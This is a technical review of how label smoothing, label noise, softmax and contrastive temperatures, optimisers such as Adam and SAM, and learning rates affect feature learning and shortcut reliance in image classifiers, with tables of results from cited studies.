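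‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The middle term contains the logit x·w_k, and the other two are usually about the same for every class. Label smoothing trains the logits of all the wrong classes to be equal, so it pulls each image towards its own class's template and to an equal distance from the templates of the other classes.

Their plots of three image networks show this pattern. Each class forms a broad cluster with ordinary labels, but the clusters are tight and evenly spaced with α = 0.1. Ordinary training also produced a gradual transition between images of poodles and tench, a kind of fish, which in principle shows how tench-like each poodle is. Smoothing virtually erased this transition. Accuracy barely changed: 86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it on CIFAR-10, 72.1% and 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and 80.9% in both cases on ImageNet. At least one of the tight clusters spread out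 again on validation images, so part of the uniformity is specific to the training set.

Müller and colleagues measured the loss of information by estimating how well the difference between two classes' logits identifies an individual image among 600 training images from those classes. This measure, mutual information, ranges from 0 to log 600 (6.4). It rose early in training and then fell. With smoothing it fell further, to slightly above log 2 (0.69), the value at which the logits distinguish only the class of an image.

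This loss of information matters in distillation, where a smaller "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student had a higher error of 0.91%. Later studies repeated the visualisations. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) confirms the tighter clusters and the erased information in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) adds that tightening also moves the clusters of similar classes further apart, making those classes easier to distinguish.

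*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) measured the same effect for nine training objectives, each with eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Its measure of class separation, R², is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. The last three columns give the accuracy of the frozen features on new tasks.

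| Training objective | ImageNet | R² | Food | Car models | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Dropout, last hidden layer | 77.5% | 0.46 | 72.6% | 54.7% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.52 | 66.3% | 45.4% | 92.0% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

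Across all nine objectives, greater class separation was associated with worse average transfer (rank correlation −0.93). Label smoothing is among the milder cases. Pets is an exception, but it fits the explanation because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so features specialised for those classes remain useful. Retraining the output layer on 40,000 ImageNet images reversed the ranking, and plain cross-entropy had the worst features.

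The lost information was probably still present earlier in the network. Networks trained with different objectives had very similar representations through roughly the first two thirds of their layers. When the whole network was fine-tuned on each new task, average accuracy was 86.3% with label smoothing and 86.2% with cross-entropy.

As with the logit penalty, these results are evidence against smoothing producing a wider range of features, but they do not test starvation directly. The details that distinguish two car models help little in predicting an ImageNet label, whereas a secondary feature does predict the label. Using that feature can therefore lower the smoothed loss if it makes the margins more even.

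### Smoothing on misclassified examples

In a later study, *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) examine which part of the smoothed loss causes harm. They show that smoothing adds to the loss α times the difference between the correct class's logit and the average logit, and they split this difference into two parts. The first compares the correct logit with smaller ones and limits confidence. The second compares it with larger ones, so it appears only when the network is wrong. This second part lowers the correct logit further, which they call error amplification.

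On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.2% accuracy without label smoothing and 75.9% with it. Using only the first part of the smoothing loss gave 76.0%, and using only the second gave 73.6%, which is below the baseline. MaxSup, an alternative to label smoothing, penalises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class, and reached 76.1%.

"Amplification" overstates the effect of the second part. With two classes, smoothing lowers the gradient weight of an example at a margin of −5 from 0.99 to 0.94, so the gradient still strongly favours the correct label. MaxSup would raise the weight to 1.04. For examples that a shortcut gets wrong, this difference is in the right direction but small.

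The effect on features was larger. In a ResNet-50, smoothing reduced the average distance between training images of the same class from 0.311 to 0.263, while MaxSup reduced it only to 0.293. A linear classifier on the frozen features then scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 74.6% after smoothing and 81.0% after MaxSup. In the earlier comparison of nine objectives, accuracy on the same task fell much less, from 92.4% to 91.6%. The baselines also differ by 11 points, so the size of the drop evidently depends on how researchers train the networks and the linear classifiers.

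Smoothing did not make networks more robust to corrupted images either. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other corruptions, the error was 35.4% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with smoothing and 36.2% with MaxSup. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

### Label noise

Flipping some labels at random has a similar effect to smoothing. If each label flips with probability q every time the network sees the example, the average loss is

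(1 − q)·ℓ(m) + q·ℓ(−m)

where ℓ is the logistic loss. This is exactly the smoothed loss with α = 2q, so flipping 10% of the labels corresponds to α = 0.2 and a target margin of log 9, or 2.2. The equivalence breaks down if the flips are drawn once and then stay fixed. A large network can memorise fixed wrong labels and become fully confident in them, so there is no longer a finite target.

Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, trained a network on data with 10% of the labels flipped, then trained it again on the correct labels. The second stage used ordinary cross-entropy, so any lasting effect must come from the starting point that the noisy stage provided. They suggest that fitting the wrong labels requires a complicated decision boundary, and that the network does not return to a simple one afterwards.

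In an appendix, Vashisht and colleagues tested label smoothing directly, with α = 0.2. The data have four coordinates. A single threshold on the first separates the classes, while the others require several thresholds because the classes alternate in bands. The researchers shuffled one coordinate at a time among the test examples and measured how far accuracy fell from 100%. A drop to 50% means the network depends entirely on that coordinate.

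| Training | First shuffled | Second shuffled | Third shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy labels first | 64.2% | 91.6% | 97.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.0% | 92.9% | 91.5% |

The standard network ignored the complex features. The network trained with label smoothing used several features at once, more so than after the noisy stage. This is the clearest case of smoothing helping secondary features that predict the label, and the within-class variance account can explain it. The classes touch at zero on the first coordinate, so some examples lie close to the threshold and have small margins. The bands on the other coordinates have gaps between them, which makes it easier to give every example a similar margin.

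On Waterbirds, the benefit was small. Vashisht and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, first on a version of the training set where every image's background matches the bird, and then on the usual version, where 5% of the images have a mismatched background. The table gives test accuracy on matched and mismatched images, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | No exceptions: matching | No exceptions: mismatched | 5% exceptions: matching | 5% exceptions: mismatched |
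|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 38.5% | 84.1% | 44.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.4% | 43.5% | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| Noisy labels first | 78.1% | 44.1% | 77.8% | 46.9% |
| Both | 77.3% | 51.1% | 78.5% | 52.2% |

Smoothing raised accuracy by about five points on mismatched images and lowered it by less than one on the others. The noisy stage mostly improved accuracy on one group at the expense of the other. But even the best result on mismatched images is close to guessing, and this kind of network is poorly suited to recognising birds, so these figures are weak evidence about modern image networks.

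Noise can also make a network depend more on an unreliable feature. Another dataset places a simple digit above an item of clothing, and the digit agrees with the label in only 95% of the training images. After standard training, the network relied mostly on the clothing, and its accuracy with the digits shuffled was 93.1%. After the noisy stage, shuffling the digits lowered accuracy to 81.2%. When cars and trucks replaced the clothing, the noisy stage made the network depend less on the vehicles, and accuracy with the vehicles shuffled rose from 87.1% to 92.3%.

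## What does the softmax temperature change?

Training with a softmax temperature T means dividing every logit by T before applying the softmax. Ordinary training uses T = 1. With two classes, the loss at margin m becomes log(1 + e^(−m/T)), and the gradient weight becomes

g(m) = (1/T) · 1/(1 + e^(m/T))

Practitioners also change the temperature after training, usually to make a network's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. Like logit normalisation after training, this changes the network's confidence but not the features it has learned. It also leaves every predicted class the same.

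Raising the training temperature from 1 to T makes saturation occur at margins T times as large. The table shows the gradient weight as a fraction of its starting value.

| Temperature | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1.3% | 0.009% | 0% |
| 10 | 95% | 76% | 54% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 76% |

In a linear model that starts at zero, a high softmax temperature only slows training down, so it would not remedy any suppression of secondary features caused by saturation.

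### The same path, more slowly

Let w be the weights of a linear model, and let v = w/T. The logit divided by T is then v·x. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

dw/dt = (1/T) · (1/n) Σᵢ g₁(yᵢ v·xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

where g₁ is the gradient weight at T = 1. Dividing both sides by T gives

dv/dt = (1/T²) · (1/n) Σᵢ g₁(yᵢ v·xᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

Apart from the factor 1/T², this is the equation for ordinary training. If w starts at zero, so does v, and therefore

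w_T(t) = T · w₁(t/T²)

At temperature T, the weights follow the same path as at T = 1, but they are T times as large and take T² times as long to reach each point. Saturation begins at margins T times as large, but by then the dominant feature's weight is also T times as large. At any given loss, the balance between the features is therefore the same as at T = 1.

The argument holds for any loss, and for a network in the kernel regime whose initial logits are zero. In the earlier dataset with 95% ordinary examples and 5% exceptions, training with the exponential loss took 6 million units of time to reduce the ratio of the two weights to 0.39. At T = 10 it would take 600 million. Multiplying the learning rate by T² cancels the slowdown exactly.

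The equivalence fails if training stops early. In the bird-and-background example, 1,000 units of training under the exponential loss at T = 1 reduce the ratio of background weight to bird weight to 0.08. At T = 10, 1,000 units have only the effect of 10 units at T = 1, and the ratio is still above 0.20. With a fixed training budget and learning rate, a high temperature therefore favours the dominant feature.

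Weight decay also makes the temperature matter. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² equals (λT²/2)‖v‖², so T = 10 has the same effect as making weight decay 100 times stronger at T = 1. The stronger decay keeps the gradient weights closer to their starting values and weakens starvation. In the two-feature example with λ = 0.01, strengthening feature 1 reduces the response to feature 2 by about a third at T = 1 and by about a quarter at T = 10.

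At very high temperatures this form of starvation disappears, but the resulting classifier is no better. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) shows that training then reaches the same solution as a single step of gradient descent. In the bird-and-background example, one step gives the background 2.7 times the weight of the bird. The background feature is also three times as large, so it contributes 8.1 times as much to the output. The model therefore misclassifies every exception, and training no longer corrects these errors.

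### Networks whose features change

A deep network trained at a high temperature needs larger logits to reach the same confidence, so its parameters usually have to move further from their initial values, which also changes the features. Agarwala and colleagues calculate that the time until the features change noticeably is proportional to 1/T, if training time is measured in units that cancel the T² slowdown. A network with a high temperature leaves the kernel regime before it has learned much, while one with a low temperature can stay close to it throughout training.

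Separately, if the initial logits are large after division by T, the network starts with confident random guesses, which training first has to undo. In the experiments, very large initial logits lowered accuracy, but below that level their size hardly mattered.

The temperature itself mattered much more. The best value for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 was about 100 without batch normalisation and about 0.1 with it. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a temperature of 3.3 raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.4%, compared with 77.2% for label smoothing. Very high temperatures made training less stable, and some runs failed.

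Delayed saturation does not explain these gains well. Except for those with very large initial logits, the CIFAR-10 networks finished training with logits of similar size after division by T, whatever the temperature. They were therefore about equally confident, but their accuracy differed. Agarwala and colleagues conclude that the temperature affects accuracy by changing how training proceeds, not how confident the network is at the end.

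Later work suggests that a temperature is high or low only relative to the typical size of a network's logits. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, argue that the best temperature grows with the square root of the number of activations in the last hidden layer. A logit is a weighted sum of these activations, and the typical size of a sum of many independent terms grows with the square root of their number. With batch normalisation just before the output layer, their fitted formula gives a temperature of about 12 for 512 activations and 28 for 2,048.

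### Fewer directions at high temperature

A network can reach better test accuracy without learning more features. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found that high temperatures concentrate a network's representation in fewer directions. They measured the numerical rank of the matrix of logits for all images, which is the number of independent directions in which the logits vary, ignoring any that are very weak compared with the strongest. Theory predicts that this rank is one less than the number of classes once a network is fully trained.

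They also trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to measure how useful that layer was for a different dataset. The "out-of-distribution loss" in the table is the normalised drop in accuracy from the best layer to the last.

| Training data | Network | Logit rank, T = 1 | Logit rank, high T | Out-of-distribution loss, T = 1 | Out-of-distribution loss, high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
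| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 99 | 59 | 19% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |

The out-of-distribution loss and the logit rank don't always change together. On CIFAR-10, the loss nearly doubled while the rank stayed at 9. In a finer comparison on CIFAR-100, raising the temperature of a ResNet-18 from 1 to 10 tripled the loss from 10% to 30% but left the rank at 99. The rank fell only to 94 at T = 100, then to 57 at T = 200. The last layers evidently lose useful information well before the logit rank falls.

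Masarczyk and colleagues trace the fall in rank to the growth of the logits. At a high temperature, the softmax initially gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, and the network can reduce its loss only by making the logits much larger. The logits are the product of the last weight matrix and the last hidden activations, so they grow if either factor grows or if the strongest directions of the two factors line up.

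In an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, this alignment appeared early in training and across several layers. At first it appeared only for the strongest direction. Two more directions began to grow around the eighth pass through the data. The effects of aligned layers multiply. If each of eight layers amplifies one direction by a factor of 2 and another by 1.5, the first grows 256-fold and the second about 26-fold.

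The loss of directions then reinforces itself. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product that includes the layer's inputs, so its rank cannot exceed the rank of those inputs. Once the inputs vary in only a few directions, the weights can change in only a few directions.

Masarczyk and colleagues prove that rank-2 logits can produce correct, confident predictions for any number of classes. For example, the classes can sit at different points on a circle, with each class's logit equal to the cosine of the angle between the image and that class. An image at a class's position then gives that class the largest logit, and scaling up the logits makes the prediction as confident as necessary. The cross-entropy loss therefore doesn't force the network to use more than two directions.

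Other settings that make the initial logits small also lower the rank. VGG-19, an older image network, has much smaller initial logits than a ResNet, and its rank on CIFAR-100 was only 74 even at T = 1. In the eight-layer network, smaller initial weights led to a lower final rank. Using the temperature to equalise the initial logits made the final ranks nearly equal. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each image, prevented the collapse even when the logits started small.

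Masarczyk and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 networks with the same learning rate and number of passes at both temperatures, so the high-temperature networks may partly have been at an earlier stage of training. This is less of a concern on ImageNet, where they adjusted both settings to compensate for slower training and the rank still fell sharply. But like the earlier transfer tests, the out-of-distribution loss does not directly show whether the networks lost a second feature that predicts the labels they were trained on.

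### Why later saturation can mean fewer features

In a linear model with fixed features, a weight's growth rate doesn't depend on its current size. In a network with several layers, the effective weight of a feature is a product of parameters, so it grows faster when it is already large. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) solve a simple model of this kind exactly, using the squared loss.

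Suppose one feature direction is twice as strong as another, and both weights start at one millionth of the same target. When the stronger direction has covered 99% of the distance to its target, the weaker one has covered only 1%. With fixed features, the weaker one would have covered 90%. Since the model uses squared loss, saturation does not contribute to this difference.

The same kind of growth can explain why a high temperature leaves fewer directions. While the margins are small compared with T, every example keeps nearly its full gradient weight, so each direction grows exponentially at its own rate. A higher T delays saturation, which gives the fastest-growing direction more time to pull ahead. Suppose two directions start at 0.01, one grows at half the rate of the other, and saturation begins when the faster one reaches T. At T = 1, the faster direction has grown 100-fold and the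 slower one 10-fold, so the slower one is 10% as large. At T = 100, they have grown 10,000-fold and 100-fold, so the slower one is only 1% as large.

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) observed realistic networks learning in stages. They divided the output by a constant γ, which acts as a temperature, and varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. For small γ, the best learning rate grew like γ², as the linear derivation predicts. For large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time while the network's features aligned with the task, then fell, often in several steps.

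These networks trained on fresh data at every step. With enough training, those with a large γ performed at least as well as those with γ = 1. This suggests that networks can learn weaker directions later instead of losing them permanently, although Atanasov and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, not reliance on a shortcut.

George and colleagues tested shortcut learning in ResNet-18 networks on CelebA and Waterbirds. They multiplied the change in the network's output since initialisation by 0.5, 1 or 100, and adjusted the learning rate to compensate. If the initial logits are zero, these settings correspond to temperatures of 2, 1 and 0.01. They compared the networks at equal accuracy on training images that fit the shortcut.

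Early in training, the network with the lowest temperature classified the most exceptions correctly and had the highest accuracy on balanced test data. It would have done worst if earlier saturation always meant more starvation. The advantage disappeared later, and on Waterbirds the other networks ended slightly ahead. Low temperature therefore reduced the preference for the shortcut only early in training.

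### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network receives an image (the "anchor"), an altered copy (the "positive") and many other images (the "negatives"), and has to pick out the positive. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is cross-entropy whose logits are the similarities between the anchor's representation and those of the positive and each negative, divided by a temperature τ. The similarity is usually a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so the network cannot cancel the temperature by making its outputs larger, as with logit normalisation.

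A version of the rescaling argument still holds in the idealised model studied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), where the similarities between images can take any geometrically possible values. In this model, lowering the temperature from t₁ to t₂ multiplies every squared distance between representations by t₂/t₁ and changes nothing else. Raising the temperature does the same if the larger distances still fit on the sphere. Real networks are less flexible and stop training sooner, so their temperature can affect which features they learn.

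Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show how the temperature divides the gradient among the negatives. If sⱼ is the similarity of negative j to the anchor, its share of the negatives' gradient is

e^(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ)

At τ = 0.07, a negative with a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor gets about 300 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.5, but only about 7 times at τ = 0.2 and 2 times at τ = 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on "hard" negatives, those the network represents as similar to the anchor. If the temperature is too low, training mainly pushes apart images that should be similar, such as two pictures of the same kind of animal.

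Hard negatives can help a network learn a secondary feature. If the network recognises images mainly by colour, its hardest negatives have the same colour as the anchor, and it needs shape or texture to tell them apart. A low temperature puts most of the gradient on these negatives, just as an exponential loss tail shifts influence to the exceptions.

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested this on images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. They trained a ResNet-18 and then decoded each feature with a linear classifier. At high temperatures, the network represented colour well and the other two features poorly. At low temperatures, it represented shape and texture better but colour worse.

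They also prove why such a trade-off can occur. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, that feature cannot help to identify the positive, and under their assumptions the best representation ignores it. Training heavily on negatives of the same colour as the anchor therefore encourages the network to learn shape but discard colour. Reducing the loss further does not solve this, since across 33 networks, those with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse.

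Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which avoids the trade-off by adding a second version of the loss. This version lowers the positive's logit by ε/τ and raises every negative's logit by ε/τ. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the positive needs an extra lead of 4 before this version saturates to the same degree as the original. The negatives keep the same weights relative to one another, so the change delays saturation without shifting the emphasis between easy and hard negatives. All three features improved at each of the three temperatures tested, which supports the saturation account better than the temperature results do.

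Later experiments found a less regular pattern. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the same kind of coloured shapes and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit added as a fourth image channel. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier for each feature.

| Feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.25 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
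| Texture | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Shape | 66% | 81% | 44% |
| Handwritten digit | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Photographed object | 29% | 10% | 10% |

Accuracy on shape was highest at the middle temperature, and accuracy on colour did not drop at any temperature. The digit almost completely suppressed the photographed object. The lowest temperature helped a little, but no temperature came close to preventing this suppression. Implicit feature modification raised accuracy on shape to 99% but reached only 11% on the photographed object, where guessing would give 10%.

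Zhang and colleagues got much better results by changing the negatives. They trained a network, grouped the images by their representations, and then trained again with negatives only from the anchor's own group. Images in a group tend to share the dominant feature, so the next network has to use other features. Combining the representations from three stages raised accuracy on the photographed object to between 83% and 87% at all three temperatures, and accuracy on the digit stayed at 98% or 99%.

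## Is saturation the cause, or gradient descent itself?

A network may neglect a secondary feature because of saturation, or because gradient descent favours the dominant feature however large the gradient is. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to keep the loss fixed, change the optimiser and see whether the network learns different features.

The comparison is most informative when the networks stop at the same training loss. Shrinking the whole gradient by the same factor slows gradient descent but, with very small steps, doesn't change the path the parameters take. It therefore cannot affect which features a network uses by the time it reaches a given loss. Saturation can affect this only by reducing some examples' gradient weights more than others'.

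### Adam and gradient descent

Without its averaging over recent steps, Adam becomes sign gradient descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether each one goes up or down. This makes a large difference in the earlier linear examples.

When every example contains two cues, of sizes 3 and 1, the smaller cue supplies 10% of the output under gradient descent. Sign descent gives the cues equal weights, so the smaller one supplies 25%. These shares stay the same throughout training for any loss that keeps decreasing, so saturation does not cause the difference.

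In the class where only a tenth of the examples have a rare feature, sign descent gives the rare feature the same weight as the common one, because the two features' gradients always have the same sign. Gradient descent gives the rare feature at most a tenth of the common feature's weight, even with a loss that never saturates.

Sign descent counteracts saturation in the example with a bird feature of ±1 and a background feature of ±3. Under the exponential loss, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 needs about 100 million steps to bring the ratio of background weight to bird weight down to 0.04. Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 needs about 1,300 steps, because its steps do not shrink with the gradient.

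Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, prove a general result about how the optimiser affects the final solution. They study steepest descent, a family of methods that choose the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. Measuring size by ordinary length gives gradient descent. Measuring it by the largest change in any single parameter gives sign descent, apart from the overall step size. For a network f with parameters θ, any direction that training approaches must satisfy the first-order conditions for this problem:

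minimise ‖θ‖ subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example

The norm ‖θ‖ also measures the optimiser's steps. The loss tail therefore explains the constraint on the margins, while the optimiser determines which solution counts as smallest. The theorem covers cross-entropy and the exponential loss with very small steps, once the network has fitted its training data. It also requires that multiplying all the parameters by a constant c multiplies the logit by a fixed power of c.

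In a deep network, a solution can satisfy the first-order conditions without being the best one, and the conditions do not identify which features it uses. It is also unclear how far the result applies to Adam. Tsilivis and colleagues describe earlier proofs that disagree. When the analysis keeps the small constant in Adam's denominator, Adam has the same limit as gradient descent, but in a proof for linear models that omits the constant, it has the limit of sign descent.

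The sign-descent norm also doesn't always favour the right feature. It depends only on the size of the largest weight, so putting a weight of 0.1 on each of 298 noise coordinates gives the same norm as putting it on just one. This could make the exceptions easier to memorise in the linear task of Puli and colleagues.

*The Rich and the Simple* proves that gradient descent can neglect a feature without any saturation. The data lie in a plane, with the negative class in one cluster on the left and the positive class in two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. Horizontal position separates the classes fairly well, but vertical position adds information because only positive examples tend to lie far above or below the axis, so the best boundary is bent.

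The model is a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights. The loss is ℓ(m) = −m, which has a gradient weight of 1 at every margin, so no example ever saturates. Gradient descent still turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis and produces a straight boundary that ignores vertical position. Sign descent turns the units with positive output weights 45° up or down, which produces a bent boundary.

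The difference arises because each of these units has a smaller vertical gradient than horizontal gradient, and under gradient descent this imbalance keeps pulling the unit towards the horizontal axis. Sign descent makes the two steps equal in size. The proof assumes unlimited data and well-separated clusters. The effect on accuracy is small. In an experiment with cross-entropy and 5,000 examples, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than that of gradient descent.

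The gap was larger when a shortcut learned in training failed on the test data. In one experiment, a two-layer network had to distinguish the handwritten digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, and a small coloured patch in the corner also identified the class. The researchers trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, stopping both runs at a loss of 0.005. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam.

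Another experiment compared SGD and Adam on 50-bit inputs. The label was a complicated function of eight bits, the core feature, and one other bit was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. At the lowest training loss that both optimisers reached, test accuracy was 89.6% with SGD and 97.9% with Adam. The correlation between the decoded core feature and its true value was 0.51 with SGD and 0.87 with Adam. With a different random initialisation, the gap in correlation was smaller, with 0.75 for SGD and 0.84 for Adam.

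Because the training losses matched, Adam's advantage in these two experiments cannot come simply from continuing to learn after the gradients have shrunk. A more likely reason is that Adam scales each parameter's update separately, although the two optimisers also took steps of different sizes.

The results are less clear on standard benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for pretrained networks, averaged over four runs. The MultiNLI task is to decide how two sentences relate, and negation words act as a shortcut for "contradiction".

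| Dataset | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

The differences on the two image datasets are within the variation between runs, even though the researchers tried four combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Adam and only one for SGD. The large gain on CivilComments may be weak evidence about shortcuts. Average accuracy also rose, from 73.0% to 83.7%, apparently because SGD trained the language model poorly in general. On MultiNLI, average accuracy rose by less than two points, so the 13-point gain on the worst group is better evidence that Adam reduced reliance on the shortcut.

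### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes where the optimiser measures the gradient. It first takes a step uphill, of fixed length ρ, to nearby parameters with a higher loss. It computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters w:

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

Researchers developed sharpness-aware minimization to find "flat" minima, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) identifies a separate effect on the features a network learns.

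They analyse a network whose last layer has one input for an easy feature and one for a hard feature. Let Φ_easy and Φ_hard be these inputs, and v_easy and v_hard their output weights. The contribution of one example to the downhill direction for the earlier layers is then

g(m) · y · (v_easy ∇Φ_easy + v_hard ∇Φ_hard)

In a simplified version of SAM, only the output weights take the uphill step. This step lowers the margins of confident examples, which increases their gradient weights g(m). It also changes v_easy and v_hard, which act as separate learning rates for the two features.

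For example, suppose that the uphill step lowers v_easy from 2 to 1 but v_hard only from 1 to 0.9. The gradient for the hard feature is then multiplied by 0.9 times as much as that for the easy feature, up from 0.5 times. The gradient weights change as follows:

| Signed contributions (y·Φ_easy, y·Φ_hard) | Margin before | Gradient weight before | Margin after | Gradient weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
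| Both features correct (2, 1) | 5 | 0.0067 | 2.9 | 0.052 |
| Only the easy feature correct (2, −1) | 3 | 0.047 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Only the hard feature correct (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

With equal numbers of these examples, the share of the total gradient weight on examples where only the easy feature is correct rises from 15% to 42% after the uphill step. The network can learn the most about the hard feature from these examples, but the easy feature had left them with little gradient before the step.

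Springer and colleagues tested both effects on data where the easy feature was a simple left–right split and the hard one was two interleaved spirals. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. SGD represented the spirals poorly, while the simplified SAM learned both features. They then built one training method that changed only the gradient weights and another that changed only the learning rates of the features. Each method reduced the error on the spirals by a similar amount, and the two together matched the simplified SAM.

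Changing the gradient weights alone helped, which is some of the most direct evidence that saturation can hold back a secondary feature. Changing the features' learning rates also helped, so saturation was not the only obstacle even in this simple case. Changing the gradient weights also redistributed influence between examples, so the test does not isolate the effect of making the weights larger.

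For image data, Springer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on balanced data to decode each feature from the network's last hidden layer. They called the feature with the lower decoding error after SGD training "easy".

| Dataset | Easier feature | Error with SGD | Error with SAM | Harder feature | Error with SGD | Error with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | 10.9% | 8.7% | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
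| Waterbirds | Bird | 11.7% | 7.8% | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digit with photograph | Digit | 0.1% | 0.1% | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digit with clothing | Digit | 5.8% | 0.3% | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

Measured by decoding error, the "hard" feature in Waterbirds is the background, although it is usually regarded as the dominant one. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA started from ImageNet weights, which probably made the bird easier to decode. SAM improved the bird feature more than the background, which supports the claim that SAM helps networks learn the core feature, but not that it always favours the feature with the higher decoding error.

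SAM also made the gradient weights on CelebA and Waterbirds more even, as the simplified analysis predicts. Springer and colleagues could not check the effect on learning rates for these datasets, because ordinary networks do not keep the features in separate inputs.

### Large learning rates and weight decay

A larger learning rate can change what a deep network learns, not only how fast it learns. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of image network at many learning rates. They trained most of the networks using SGD without weight decay until the networks classified every training example correctly.

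Larger learning rates consistently improved accuracy on test data where the shortcut was uninformative. With a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, where 2.5% of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, accuracy rose from about 70% at the lowest learning rates to about 90% at the highest that trained reliably. Results were similar for images that paired a digit with a photographed object, and for a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. Large learning rates also matched or outperformed focal loss, a variant of SAM, and changes to batch size or momentum.

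Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that depends on saturation rather than on preventing it. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, so it classifies ordinary images correctly and exceptions incorrectly. A large learning rate makes the parameters and logits grow quickly, and the network becomes confident on both groups. Because it is correct on the ordinary images, their gradient shrinks, and the exceptions then have most of the influence on training.

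Suppose 2.5% of the images are exceptions with a margin of −k, and the ordinary images have a margin of k. At k = 1, the exceptions contribute 10% of the loss and 7% of the gradient weight. At k = 5, they contribute 95% of the loss and 79% of the gradient weight. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that if the network follows the shortcut and all its logits grow by a factor of k, the ratio of the exceptions' loss to the ordinary images' loss can grow like k·e^(αk) for some positive α.

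Their evidence is that the learning rates with the best test accuracy were also those at which the exceptions' share of the loss peaked highest during training. This fits the explanation, but the learning rate could have caused both effects independently. A stronger test would change the exceptions' share of the loss while keeping the learning rate fixed.

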